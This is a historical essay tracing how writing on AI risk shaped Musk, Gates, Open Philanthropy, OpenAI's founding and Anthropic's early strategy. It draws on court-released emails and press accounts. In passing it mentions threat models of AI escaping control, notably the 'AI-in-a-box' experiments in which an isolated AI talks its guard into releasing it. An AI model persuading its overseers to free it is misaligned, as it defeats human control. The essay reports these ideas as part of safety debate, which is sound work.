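Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. By that reasoning, someone who fears AI should hesitate before starting another laboratory. Musk helped start one 16 months after he recommended Bostrom's book, though nothing shows that he had read their paper on AI races.

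### Elon Musk

On 3 August 2014 Musk told his Twitter followers that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second post he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The American edition of the book was not due until 1 September, according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014).

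The posts are strong evidence that Musk knew the book, but he was worried about AI before it came out. By Hassabis's account, the two men had discussed the danger in 2012. Musk also invested in DeepMind before the book was published. According to Fortune (2017), he said on CNBC in 2014 that he had done so to "keep an eye" on AI rather than to make a profit.

Musk also expected trouble much sooner than the book gave him reason to. In a comment on the website Edge.org, he wrote that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most, and that people without direct contact with groups like DeepMind could not know how fast the field was moving. His sense of urgency therefore probably came more from DeepMind than from Bostrom. KitGuru's *Elon Musk thinks that we should be worried about AI technology* reports that the comment later disappeared, but that a Reddit user had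 copied it.

### Bill Gates

Gates's opinion changed more visibly. In a 2010 article about aid to Africa, he remarked that some people would count super-intelligent computers among the world's future problems, but he did not. He wrote that bioterrorism and pandemics were the only threats he could foresee killing more than a billion people. The passage is quoted in the LessWrong post *Superintelligent AI mentioned as a possible risk by Bill Gates*.

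By 21 January 2015, Gates had told the journalist Steven Levy that an AI whose goals conflicted with ours was "very worthy of study and time". Another LessWrong post, *Bill Gates*, reproduces the exchange. Gates said his view was closer to Musk's and Bill Joy's than to Google's. Joy, a computer scientist, had called in 2000 for a halt to some research, but Gates did not want anyone to stop or slow down. A week later, answering questions on Reddit, Gates said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*.

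Gates recommended Bostrom's book that March, on a panel with Musk and Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015). At the same event, Gates called it "fantastic" that China was spending more on basic research. He was commenting on Li's proposal for a national project, with help from the army, to make China a leader in AI, the South China Morning Post reported. In June 2016, Gates recommended the book again and called AI the "holy grail" of computing, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*.

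*Superintelligence* came out after Gates had dismissed the risk and before he expressed concern about it. But in his January remarks he named Musk, not Bostrom, and a conversation with Musk would explain the change about as well. There is only weak evidence that the book changed his mind, and even less that it changed what he did.

### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's grant

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, held a conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico. According to Metacast's podcast episode *The Scouts*, the guests included people building AI, such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, and people worried about it, such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk.

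All three founders of DeepMind signed an open letter that came out the same month, as did the leading researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They asked for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", which few people would oppose. An accompanying list of research priorities mentioned loss of control as one of many subjects, and it quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who were mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

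Someone could therefore sign the letter without accepting Bostrom's argument. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, signed it. Later that month he said he "fundamentally" did not believe that AI posed any great risk, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

Musk's $10 million went to FLI to distribute as research grants. FLI asked for proposals on proving that a system meets its specification, ensuring that the specification is right, securing AI against manipulation and keeping it under human control. It also invited work on law, ethics, economics and education. More than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of Musk's money was for a centre led by Bostrom.

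Musk's gift was large for such a small field. MIRI took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and Bostrom's institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. The gift was more than four times those amounts combined.

Musk had recommended the book five months earlier, and his money paid for work on the problem it describes, some of it under Bostrom. That is moderate evidence that the book influenced the grant. But Musk had also talked to Hassabis and attended the conference, and either could have been enough to persuade someone who was already worried.

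### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell to find causes where donors could do the most good. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. He also argued that advanced AI might arrive first as tools, which do not have goals of their own, and that this could considerably change how people should prepare for agents that pursue goals.

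In August 2015 the project's staff published GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which recommended *Superintelligence*, without endorsing all of it, and quoted it at length with page numbers. This makes them the book's best-documented readers. They judged the risks highly uncertain but plausible, and thought the stakes large enough to justify preparing. They still listed Karnofsky's point about tools among their uncertainties.

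The same report contains an account, written at the time, of how the staff reached their position. They already knew the arguments when they started, because GiveWell had interviewed Jaan Tallinn and members of the Singularity Institute in 2011, and Karnofsky had discussed strategy with MIRI in 2013. But they were puzzled about why mainstream computer scientists seemed to ignore the subject. The staff talked to several of these scientists in early 2014, then paused most of their work when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, which they attended.

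So the conference and the letter probably mattered more to Open Philanthropy than the book did, because they addressed the doubt that was holding it back. The staff admitted they did not know whether the signatories were endorsing research on loss of control. If they were, that was a reason to take the problem seriously; if not, the staff reasoned, experts were signing without engaging with the question, which was also a reason to worry. The second inference is weaker, because experts who have not thought about a danger provide no evidence that it is real, although their inattention suggests that a donor could find neglected work to fund.

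Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the project's two scientific advisers on AI. He suggested that the effect of advanced AI on rivalry between nations might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. Open Philanthropy's staff thought it was too early to advocate regulation, whereas Musk had called for it in October 2014, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

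### Objections from AI researchers

Many researchers were unimpressed by warnings from outside their field. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) begins by observing that Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking did not work on AI. It then quotes Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who complained that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", even though a program can be very good at something without having a will of its own.

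The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that sceptics kept changing their objection. First they had said only cranks worried about AI, and once famous people did too, they said no real experts agreed. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was one expert who did. He thought many critics were attacking a story about conscious, angry machines, when the real concern was a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. Etzioni's objection is stronger than theirs, because Bostrom's argument depends on an AI that acts on goals, and Open Philanthropy also doubted that such systems would come first.

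In March 2016 Etzioni asked 193 senior researchers, all honoured as Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 80 answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat.

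Dafoe and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unworried. Bostrom had cited a survey that did ask the 100 most-cited AI researchers about threats, and more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that the discussion needed data like his own.

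Dafoe and Russell were right about the limits of what the survey could prove, because a danger can be worth preparing for even if it is 30 years away. But a quarter of the 80 respondents disagreed with Bostrom and thought superintelligence would never arrive, and none expected it nearly as soon as Musk did.

### Whether the book changed minds

In the spring of 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article about the dangers of AI. Russell had discussed Bostrom's paperclip argument with GiveWell that February. Some of these people had encountered Bostrom's ideas through his earlier work, so he could have influenced a reader a good deal even if the book itself had little effect.

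The book probably did more to organize concern about AI than to create it. It gave people who were already uneasy a careful argument from a university press that they could recommend to others. Gates, Musk and Open Philanthropy all recommended it, as did Sam Altman in his 2015 blog post. The Future of Humanity Institute promoted it with an endorsement from Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research, who said that every intelligent person should read it. Without the book, Musk would very likely still have been afraid of AI, but he might have found it harder to interest other people.

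The book gave its readers much less help in deciding what to do. Brundage thought its closing chapters on strategy were lucid but abstract, with few concrete proposals. Bostrom wanted AI projects to collaborate and superintelligence to benefit all of humanity, but he did not explain how to get competing companies to cooperate. Musk, Gates, and Open Philanthropy could therefore all recommend the book while Musk called for regulation, Gates opposed slowing down, and Open Philanthropy considered regulation premature.

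## Risk writing in the founding of OpenAI, 2015–2018

In his book, Bostrom left readers to work out what to do about superintelligence. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both recommended the book before they decided to start OpenAI in 2015. Much of their correspondence is now public because Musk later sued over what became of OpenAI. The emails support the view that fear of AI was a real reason for founding it. But the founders wrote more about the wrong people controlling AI than about Bostrom's main worry, that nobody would control it, and several of the beliefs that led them to build AI did not come from risk writing.

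### Altman's two posts

Altman recommended Bostrom in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post he published in late February 2015, and he published a sequel in early March. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), dated 6 March, places the sequel "this week". VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation*, published the same day as the sequel, places the first post in the previous week.

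In the first post, Altman repeated Bostrom's argument that a superhuman machine might wipe people out to get resources for some other goal. He compared this to how we kill bacteria when we wash our hands, without wishing them ill. He also thought progress might look slow and then "go vertical", although he allowed that it might be gradual.

In the second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on every government to regulate superhuman AI through a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no outside connection, get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that such safeguards would prevent anything except accidents, because people would always be the weak link. He cited the "AI-in-a-box" thought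 experiments, in which an isolated AI talks its human guard into releasing it. Yudkowsky had made these well known, so Altman's reading probably went beyond Bostrom. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with a part in the decision to start OpenAI. Another of the post's proposals, a rule that the first superhuman AI must never harm humanity, came from Isaac Asimov's robot stories.

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei. The others included Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI. So by March 2015 Altman was discussing AI risk with people who worked on it, as well as reading about it.

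Altman wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he wanted to fund groups that followed the rules. He also wrote that what happened with the first superhuman AI would be very important. He did not propose a new laboratory in either post, but someone with these views already has some reason to want a good developer to build that AI first.

### From a warning to a laboratory

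*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with an email that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start the project, that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world, and that the researchers receive startup-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

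A month later, Altman proposed that the laboratory create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the version of the future that "seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people (Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) would decide how to use it when the right choice was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

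Together with the two posts, these emails contain an argument with six premises, and only some of them come from risk writing.

| Premise | Where Altman stated it | Source in risk writing |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI could wipe out humanity without malice | February post | Yes: Bostrom, whom he recommended |
| Nobody can stop people from building it | May email | Partly: Jaan Tallinn, for one, had no doubt in 2011 that people would soon create AI |
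| The first such system matters enormously | March post | Yes: it resembles Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" |
| Google should not be first | May email | No |
| A new laboratory could compete | May email, which says it could hire many of the top 50 or so researchers | No |
| Spreading AI widely is the safest course | June email | No: Bostrom wanted projects to collaborate, and Hassabis wanted a single careful one |

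The argument depends heavily on the second premise, but Altman didn't defend it in the email. Even if nobody can stop AI, people might still be able to delay it, and in March he had thought regulation could at least slow some developers down. The third and sixth premises are also hard to reconcile. If the first superhuman system will be powerful enough to decide the future, AI can be spread widely afterwards only if that system's makers choose to share it and can still control it. Being first matters much less if many groups will have systems of about equal strength. Altman might have replied that a good first builder would share, but this assumes that builders can control what they have built, which Bostrom had spent most of a book doubting.

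The decision to build a laboratory also changed the timetable for seeking regulation. Altman had asked governments to act in March, and he and Musk had been planning a public letter calling for regulation. In June, Altman proposed releasing the letter, with or without Musk's signature, only after the laboratory was under way.

Altman had published his fear of AI three months before the first of these emails, so he did not invent it for Musk. He may have added the preference for "someone other than Google" because Musk wanted to hear it, since he had not mentioned Google in either post.

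Musk's emails reveal more about why he joined. The Oakland federal court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required lawyers to publish each exhibit on the day it was admitted, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) kept a running list. In one exhibit, from November 2015, Musk offered as much of his time as would be useful, even if that somewhat hurt SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, he wrote, "action should follow belief". The email directly links his belief to his decision, but it does not establish where the belief came from, and Musk had been hearing about the danger from Hassabis since 2012.

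In the same exchange, Musk suggested naming the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The phrase alludes to *The Lord of the Rings*, in which a single ring gives its owner power over everyone else.

The founders expressed their fears more plainly in private emails than in the press release, which suggests they did not invent them for publicity. On 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Neither draft mentioned extinction or loss of control. Both promised to benefit humanity without having to make money, and both said, "in the spirit of liberty", that a few people should not hold all the power of AI. Musk wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent.

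### "Should AI Be Open?"

Six days after OpenAI launched, Scott Alexander criticized its plan in a long post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Altman had just told the journalist Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, which Alexander thought could lead to human extinction.

He began with a parable in which some worried elites in 1920 foresee the atomic bomb and fear that one country will monopolize it. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car-engine parts, but that blows up half the planet if the maker gets a detail wrong. They mail the instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

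For AI, Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test a system until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. Dr. Good might still win if the best researchers join him and they stay ahead. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

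The argument depends on two conditions. The first is the fast takeoff that Bostrom described, which Alexander called a *hard takeoff*. Alexander's evidence was that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with sharp spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. He concluded that small changes in a brain can bring enormous changes in ability. The second condition is that AI is hard to control. Google can quietly fix its maps when they direct a driver off a cliff, but a machine more powerful than its makers might not accept a fix.

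Alexander agreed that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI progressed slowly and was easy to control, since the main question would then be who owned it. But he considered an ordinary monopoly a tolerable evil, because competitors had eventually got around Microsoft's dominance of computing. He was even relaxed about a villain controlling the first superintelligence, because he thought any human control over it would be more than we have a right to expect.

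The comparison with evolution is suggestive at best. Biological brains differ greatly from the weapons that societies build, and much of the time between spears and bombs went into accumulating knowledge rather than growing brains. Alexander's argument also depended on Dr. Good having a lead worth protecting. Yet he reported hearing from people in the field that several Dr. Amorals were already rushing ahead, and he guessed that OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who knew this. Secrecy would do little to help a Dr. Good who was behind. Still, Alexander had found the weak point in Altman's argument, which was that Altman feared the first superhuman AI but planned to give it to everybody.

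On 2 January 2016 someone sent Musk a link to the essay. The compilation blacks out the sender's name, but The Verge identifies him as Demis Hassabis, and Internal Tech Emails (2026) reprints the message with his name. Hassabis told Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and was "actually very dangerous", and asked for his counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, whom OpenAI had just hired from Google. Sutskever's reply summarized the essay accurately. He wrote that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute this, and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone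 should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

Musk answered, "Yup." The whole exchange seems to have taken about an hour.

These emails are strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew Alexander's argument within about two weeks of its publication and that Sutskever accepted its logic. They also show that the founders saw openness partly as a way to attract staff, while presenting it to the public as a principle. They are much weaker evidence that the essay changed anyone's mind. Altman had written in June 2015 about deciding "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In October he proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous, and in November he planned bylaws to the same effect.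 The founders had therefore intended to hold some things back before Alexander wrote his essay.

The essay may have had a small effect on what they told the public, and the evidence for this is moderate. In March 2016 Brockman asked Musk to approve his answers to a *Wired* fact checker. He planned to say that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. This answer was more cautious than what Altman had told Levy in December, and it closely matched Sutskever's reply.

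Hassabis had a stake in the argument too. DeepMind was ahead, so it had the most to lose if a competitor gave its methods away. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his new staff. But Hassabis had believed in a single careful project since before OpenAI existed, so he may well have been sincere.

By 2018 the founders also had a commercial argument for secrecy. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk in January that publishing openly without being able to compete might just help Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and run it at a larger scale. If OpenAI later published less, Alexander's essay is only one possible reason.

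### Musk's memory and the 2015 emails

At the trial in April 2026, Musk gave a simpler account of how OpenAI began. He testified that it essentially happened because of a discussion with Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Commenters on LessWrong's *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* had already quoted him telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson the same story, so he did not make it up for the jury, but his repeating it does not make it stronger evidence.

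None of the 2015 emails in the compilation mentions Page or his remark. They show that Altman approached Musk with the proposal for the laboratory, so the quarrel could explain why Musk agreed but not why Altman asked. In writing, Musk expressed the most worry about Hassabis. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email, included in a Verge article that Digitpatrox reposted, he described a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding as "extremely alarming".

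The closest thing to a statement of purpose from the period is Musk's response to a *New York Times* query in April 2016, after Mark Zuckerberg had called his fears hysterical. Musk wrote to his chief of staff that it was wise to approach AI with caution and ensure that no one company or person controlled it, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI."

The Page story is compatible with this, since Page ran Google and Google owned DeepMind. It is also compatible with the influence of risk writing, because Musk and Page could only fall out over whether humanity's survival should come before AI's if both took seriously the idea that AI might replace us. But some of the bad feeling came after OpenAI was founded. In a September 2025 deposition, Musk said that hiring people away from DeepMind had led to a falling-out, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are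 terrified*. Ten years later, it would be easy to confuse that falling-out with the quarrel that preceded the company.

Both sides used the founding emails selectively. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports that OpenAI's lawyer cross-examined Musk about emails he wrote before the launch on how to structure the organization. In November 2015, Musk suggested a standard corporation with a nonprofit beside it in one email and preferred an independent nonprofit in another. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever.

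The nine jurors in Musk's case against OpenAI deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but on 18 May the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Because the finding concerned a missed deadline, it did not settle why the founders started the company or whether they stayed true to those reasons.

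### Google, recruits and deep learning

Fear of Google is the strongest competing explanation for OpenAI's founding. It appears in the third sentence of Altman's first email, and Musk kept raising it until he left. In November 2018, he wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as an "effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind".

The fear of DeepMind may have been mistaken. Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher there, called most of what the emails said about the company "absolute rubbish" and said its staff were "simply scientists", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). Even if it was mistaken, the fear helps explain the decision to found OpenAI, which depended to some extent on the warnings about AI. Many people in Silicon Valley disliked Google's power but did not fund a nonprofit research laboratory. Musk and Altman thought Google's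 lead in AI could decide the future of the species, an idea that came from risk writing even if Musk first heard it over lunch with Hassabis.

Progress in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, explains the timing of OpenAI's founding better than fear of AI does. Altman wrote in a footnote to his March post that neural networks had done better than he expected at captioning photographs and playing unfamiliar video games. Without such results, a group trying to build AGI would have found it much harder to raise money or hire people. But Google and Facebook saw the same results and expanded their existing laboratories, so progress in deep learning cannot explain why OpenAI began as a nonprofit and planned a safety board.

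Sutskever's arrival was more a condition for OpenAI's success than a reason to found it. OpenAI might have been a much weaker laboratory without him, but Altman had proposed the project more than six months before the launch and had not named Sutskever in either the May or the June email. On the morning of the launch, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Altman replied at 12:15 p.m., a little over an hour before the news was due out, that Sutskever had just given his word.

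The mission helped with recruitment. In February 2016 Brockman listed what competitors were paying. Wojciech Zaremba, a founding member, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI's founding team got $275,000 and a small amount of Y Combinator stock. Altman told Musk on launch day that the staff were happy to face offers from DeepMind, which did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Those who accepted lower pay presumably had other reasons to join, but these could have been open science or good colleagues as easily as the danger of AI.

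### Money and control in 2017

Commercial ambition does not explain OpenAI's founding in 2015 well, though it better explains what happened in 2017. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI later reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

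Meanwhile, OpenAI's costs were rising. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that history showed researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware, and that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project later.

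The founders then negotiated over who would own the company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create one. He argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk broke off the discussions nine minutes later.

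This may be the clearest case in the correspondence of a belief about AGI blocking a deal. Founders who saw AI as an ordinary business would have worried about a controlling shareholder, but not about what he might do to the world. Sutskever also admitted that he and Brockman had put off raising the problem because they were thinking about their shares. He compared this to the way experts ignore AI safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI.

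The fear of an AGI dictator came only partly from Bostrom. He wrote about what a project with a decisive lead could do, but he worried most about an AI that would obey nobody. People feared one man having too much power long before Bostrom or Alexander, and Alexander had considered that the lesser danger.

Two days later, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis that they would stay with the nonprofit. According to Musk's court filing, Brockman wrote in his diary on 6 November that they truly wanted the for-profit version. OpenAI published more of that day's notes in *The truth Elon left out* and accused Musk of quoting them out of context. On either reading, the founders were seriously considering a for-profit company within weeks of saying they would not start one. In August 2018, while asking for Musk's comments on a plan to bring in investors, Altman told him that he would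 probably take no shares and wrote, "I'm not doing this for the money anyway."

Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI a grant in March 2017, also took a side in that year's negotiations. On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Karnofsky was "irked" by the move towards a for-profit and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. Zilis was relaying Altman's account of what Karnofsky had said, so the details are uncertain. If the account is right, a funder who had come to AI through the risk literature was prepared to give OpenAI more money to remain a nonprofit. The nonprofit-only structure lasted until March 2019, when OpenAI announced a company with capped profits.

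### The Charter

Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI published a Charter on 9 April. The Verge listed "long-term safety" and "broadly distributed benefits" among the Charter's principles. The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first.

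OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival that is about to win is hard to explain as business strategy, since companies do not normally make such promises. It makes sense if losing a race is better than winning one carelessly, as in the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013. A team willing to help its rival has less reason to take risks with safety, and the three had recommended that teams build trust and merge.

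An early version of the same idea appears in an email that Brockman sent Musk ten weeks before the Charter. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He argued that OpenAI should take a "better red than dead" attitude, a Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war, and refuse to risk destroying the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". Brockman did not cite a book or a paper, so he may have worked this out for himself or heard it from a colleague. The evidence that risk writing shaped the promise is moderate. The idea is distinctive, and the founders were in regular contact with people who held it, but there is no documented source.

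Brockman also had practical reasons. He put the passage under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool". Although he wanted OpenAI to be willing to lose the race, in the same email he proposed growing from about 40 people to 900 by the end of 2020 to give it the means to win.

The promise also depended on OpenAI's opinion of its competitors. DeepMind was the project most likely to get close to AGI first, and all three of its founders had signed the 2015 letter on safe AI. But seven months before the Charter, Sutskever and Brockman had written that Hassabis might create a dictatorship. If they still believed this, DeepMind might not have qualified for OpenAI's help.

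In the terms it offered investors in August 2018, OpenAI put its principles and mission ahead of any duty to make a profit. It advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI.

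## Anthropic's founders and the first government documents, 2016–2022

Dario Amodei, who had read drafts for Altman in 2015, later led research at OpenAI and left at the end of 2020. Early in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. By the spring of 2022 the company had raised $704 million, most of it from people in circles that worried about AI. In the same years governments began to mention that worry in official documents, but they committed no money and passed no laws to address it.

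### What the founders had read

Dario Amodei almost certainly knew the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* long before he left OpenAI. He was a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2015, when its staff recommended the book. In 2016, while at Google, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents that ordinary machine-learning systems might cause. They took up Bostrom's subject but argued that researchers could discuss such accidents usefully without scenarios about superintelligent agents. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, it listed the paper among its team's earlier research.

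Anthropic's founders have attributed their belief that powerful AI might come soon to their own experiments. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) traces the belief to the mid-2010s, when some of them noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter. In 2019 several of them worked out *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data. They then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. *Core views* names no book or essay about AI risk as a source.

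Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI came to believe that more computing power would keep improving the models. He said they also believed that scale alone would not give the models good values, so someone had to work on alignment too. Only the second belief resembles anything in Bostrom, and Amodei gave this account nearly three years after he left, while running a competitor. An ordinary dispute over who should run OpenAI could also explain the departure.

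Dario Amodei's social circle is better documented than his reading. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in March 2017, it disclosed that he lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher who worked on alignment, lived there too. Anyone in that house would have heard the case for worrying about AI without having to read it. There is strong evidence that Dario Amodei knew the risk literature, but only weak evidence that any one text led him to leave OpenAI.

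### Tallinn's money and FTX's

Jaan Tallinn, who had been warning audiences about AI since 2011, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had just chaired a US commission on AI and national security and may have had quite different reasons. Tallinn had spent a decade giving time and money to work on AI risk, which is moderate evidence that fear of AI influenced his decision to invest. But he was also an experienced technology investor, and Anthropic's team had built GPT-3, so he may also have invested for commercial reasons.

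Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round in April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Two of his close associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, and Tallinn invested again. Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time and wanted the money for large-scale experiments. When FTX collapsed that November, its balance sheet listed $500 million for Anthropic, about 71% of what Anthropic had raised in the two rounds. Some of that money probably belonged to FTX's customers.

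Bankman-Fried was the best-known donor in *effective altruism*, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of them had come to rank AI among the most important problems. A book is unlikely to have persuaded him of this, since he said in a 2022 profile for the investment firm Sequoia Capital that he came close to believing no book is worth reading. Writing about AI risk may still have influenced his investment indirectly, because he took advice from people in the movement who had read it.

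### The case for working at the frontier

*Core views on AI safety* is Anthropic's fullest early answer to the objection that people who fear powerful AI should not build it.

Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 used about 250 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected a further thousandfold increase over five years. Many of its staff felt that such an increase could bring human-level performance on most tasks, and Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

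Nobody knew how to make such a system reliably safe. Anthropic compared the difficulty to chess, where a novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. People might similarly be unable to judge the work of a system more capable than they were.

The argument so far is close to Bostrom's, but Anthropic departed from him by arguing that safety researchers could not get far by reasoning alone. They might worry about problems that never arise and miss ones that do. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some remedies, such as Constitutional AI, work only on large models. In that method, a model helps to train itself using a written list of principles. Access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to retrain a system and examine its inner workings. Anthropic concluded that an organization that put safety first had to build frontier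 models itself.

Shane Legg had made a similar argument in 2011. Anthropic also expressed a milder form of Altman's belief that nobody could stop AI. It wrote that it might prefer the change to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected rather than the ones it hoped for.

Anthropic admitted that safety research on large models might speed up the release of dangerous ones, and it called balancing the research against that risk central to its strategy. As an example, it said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun to release Claude only once its gap with the best public systems had narrowed.

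Its plan also depended on how hard alignment would turn out to be. If existing methods were nearly sufficient, Anthropic would help AI do good sooner. If the problem was hard but solvable, it would look for the solution. If the problem could not be solved, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic would gather proof of this and warn others.

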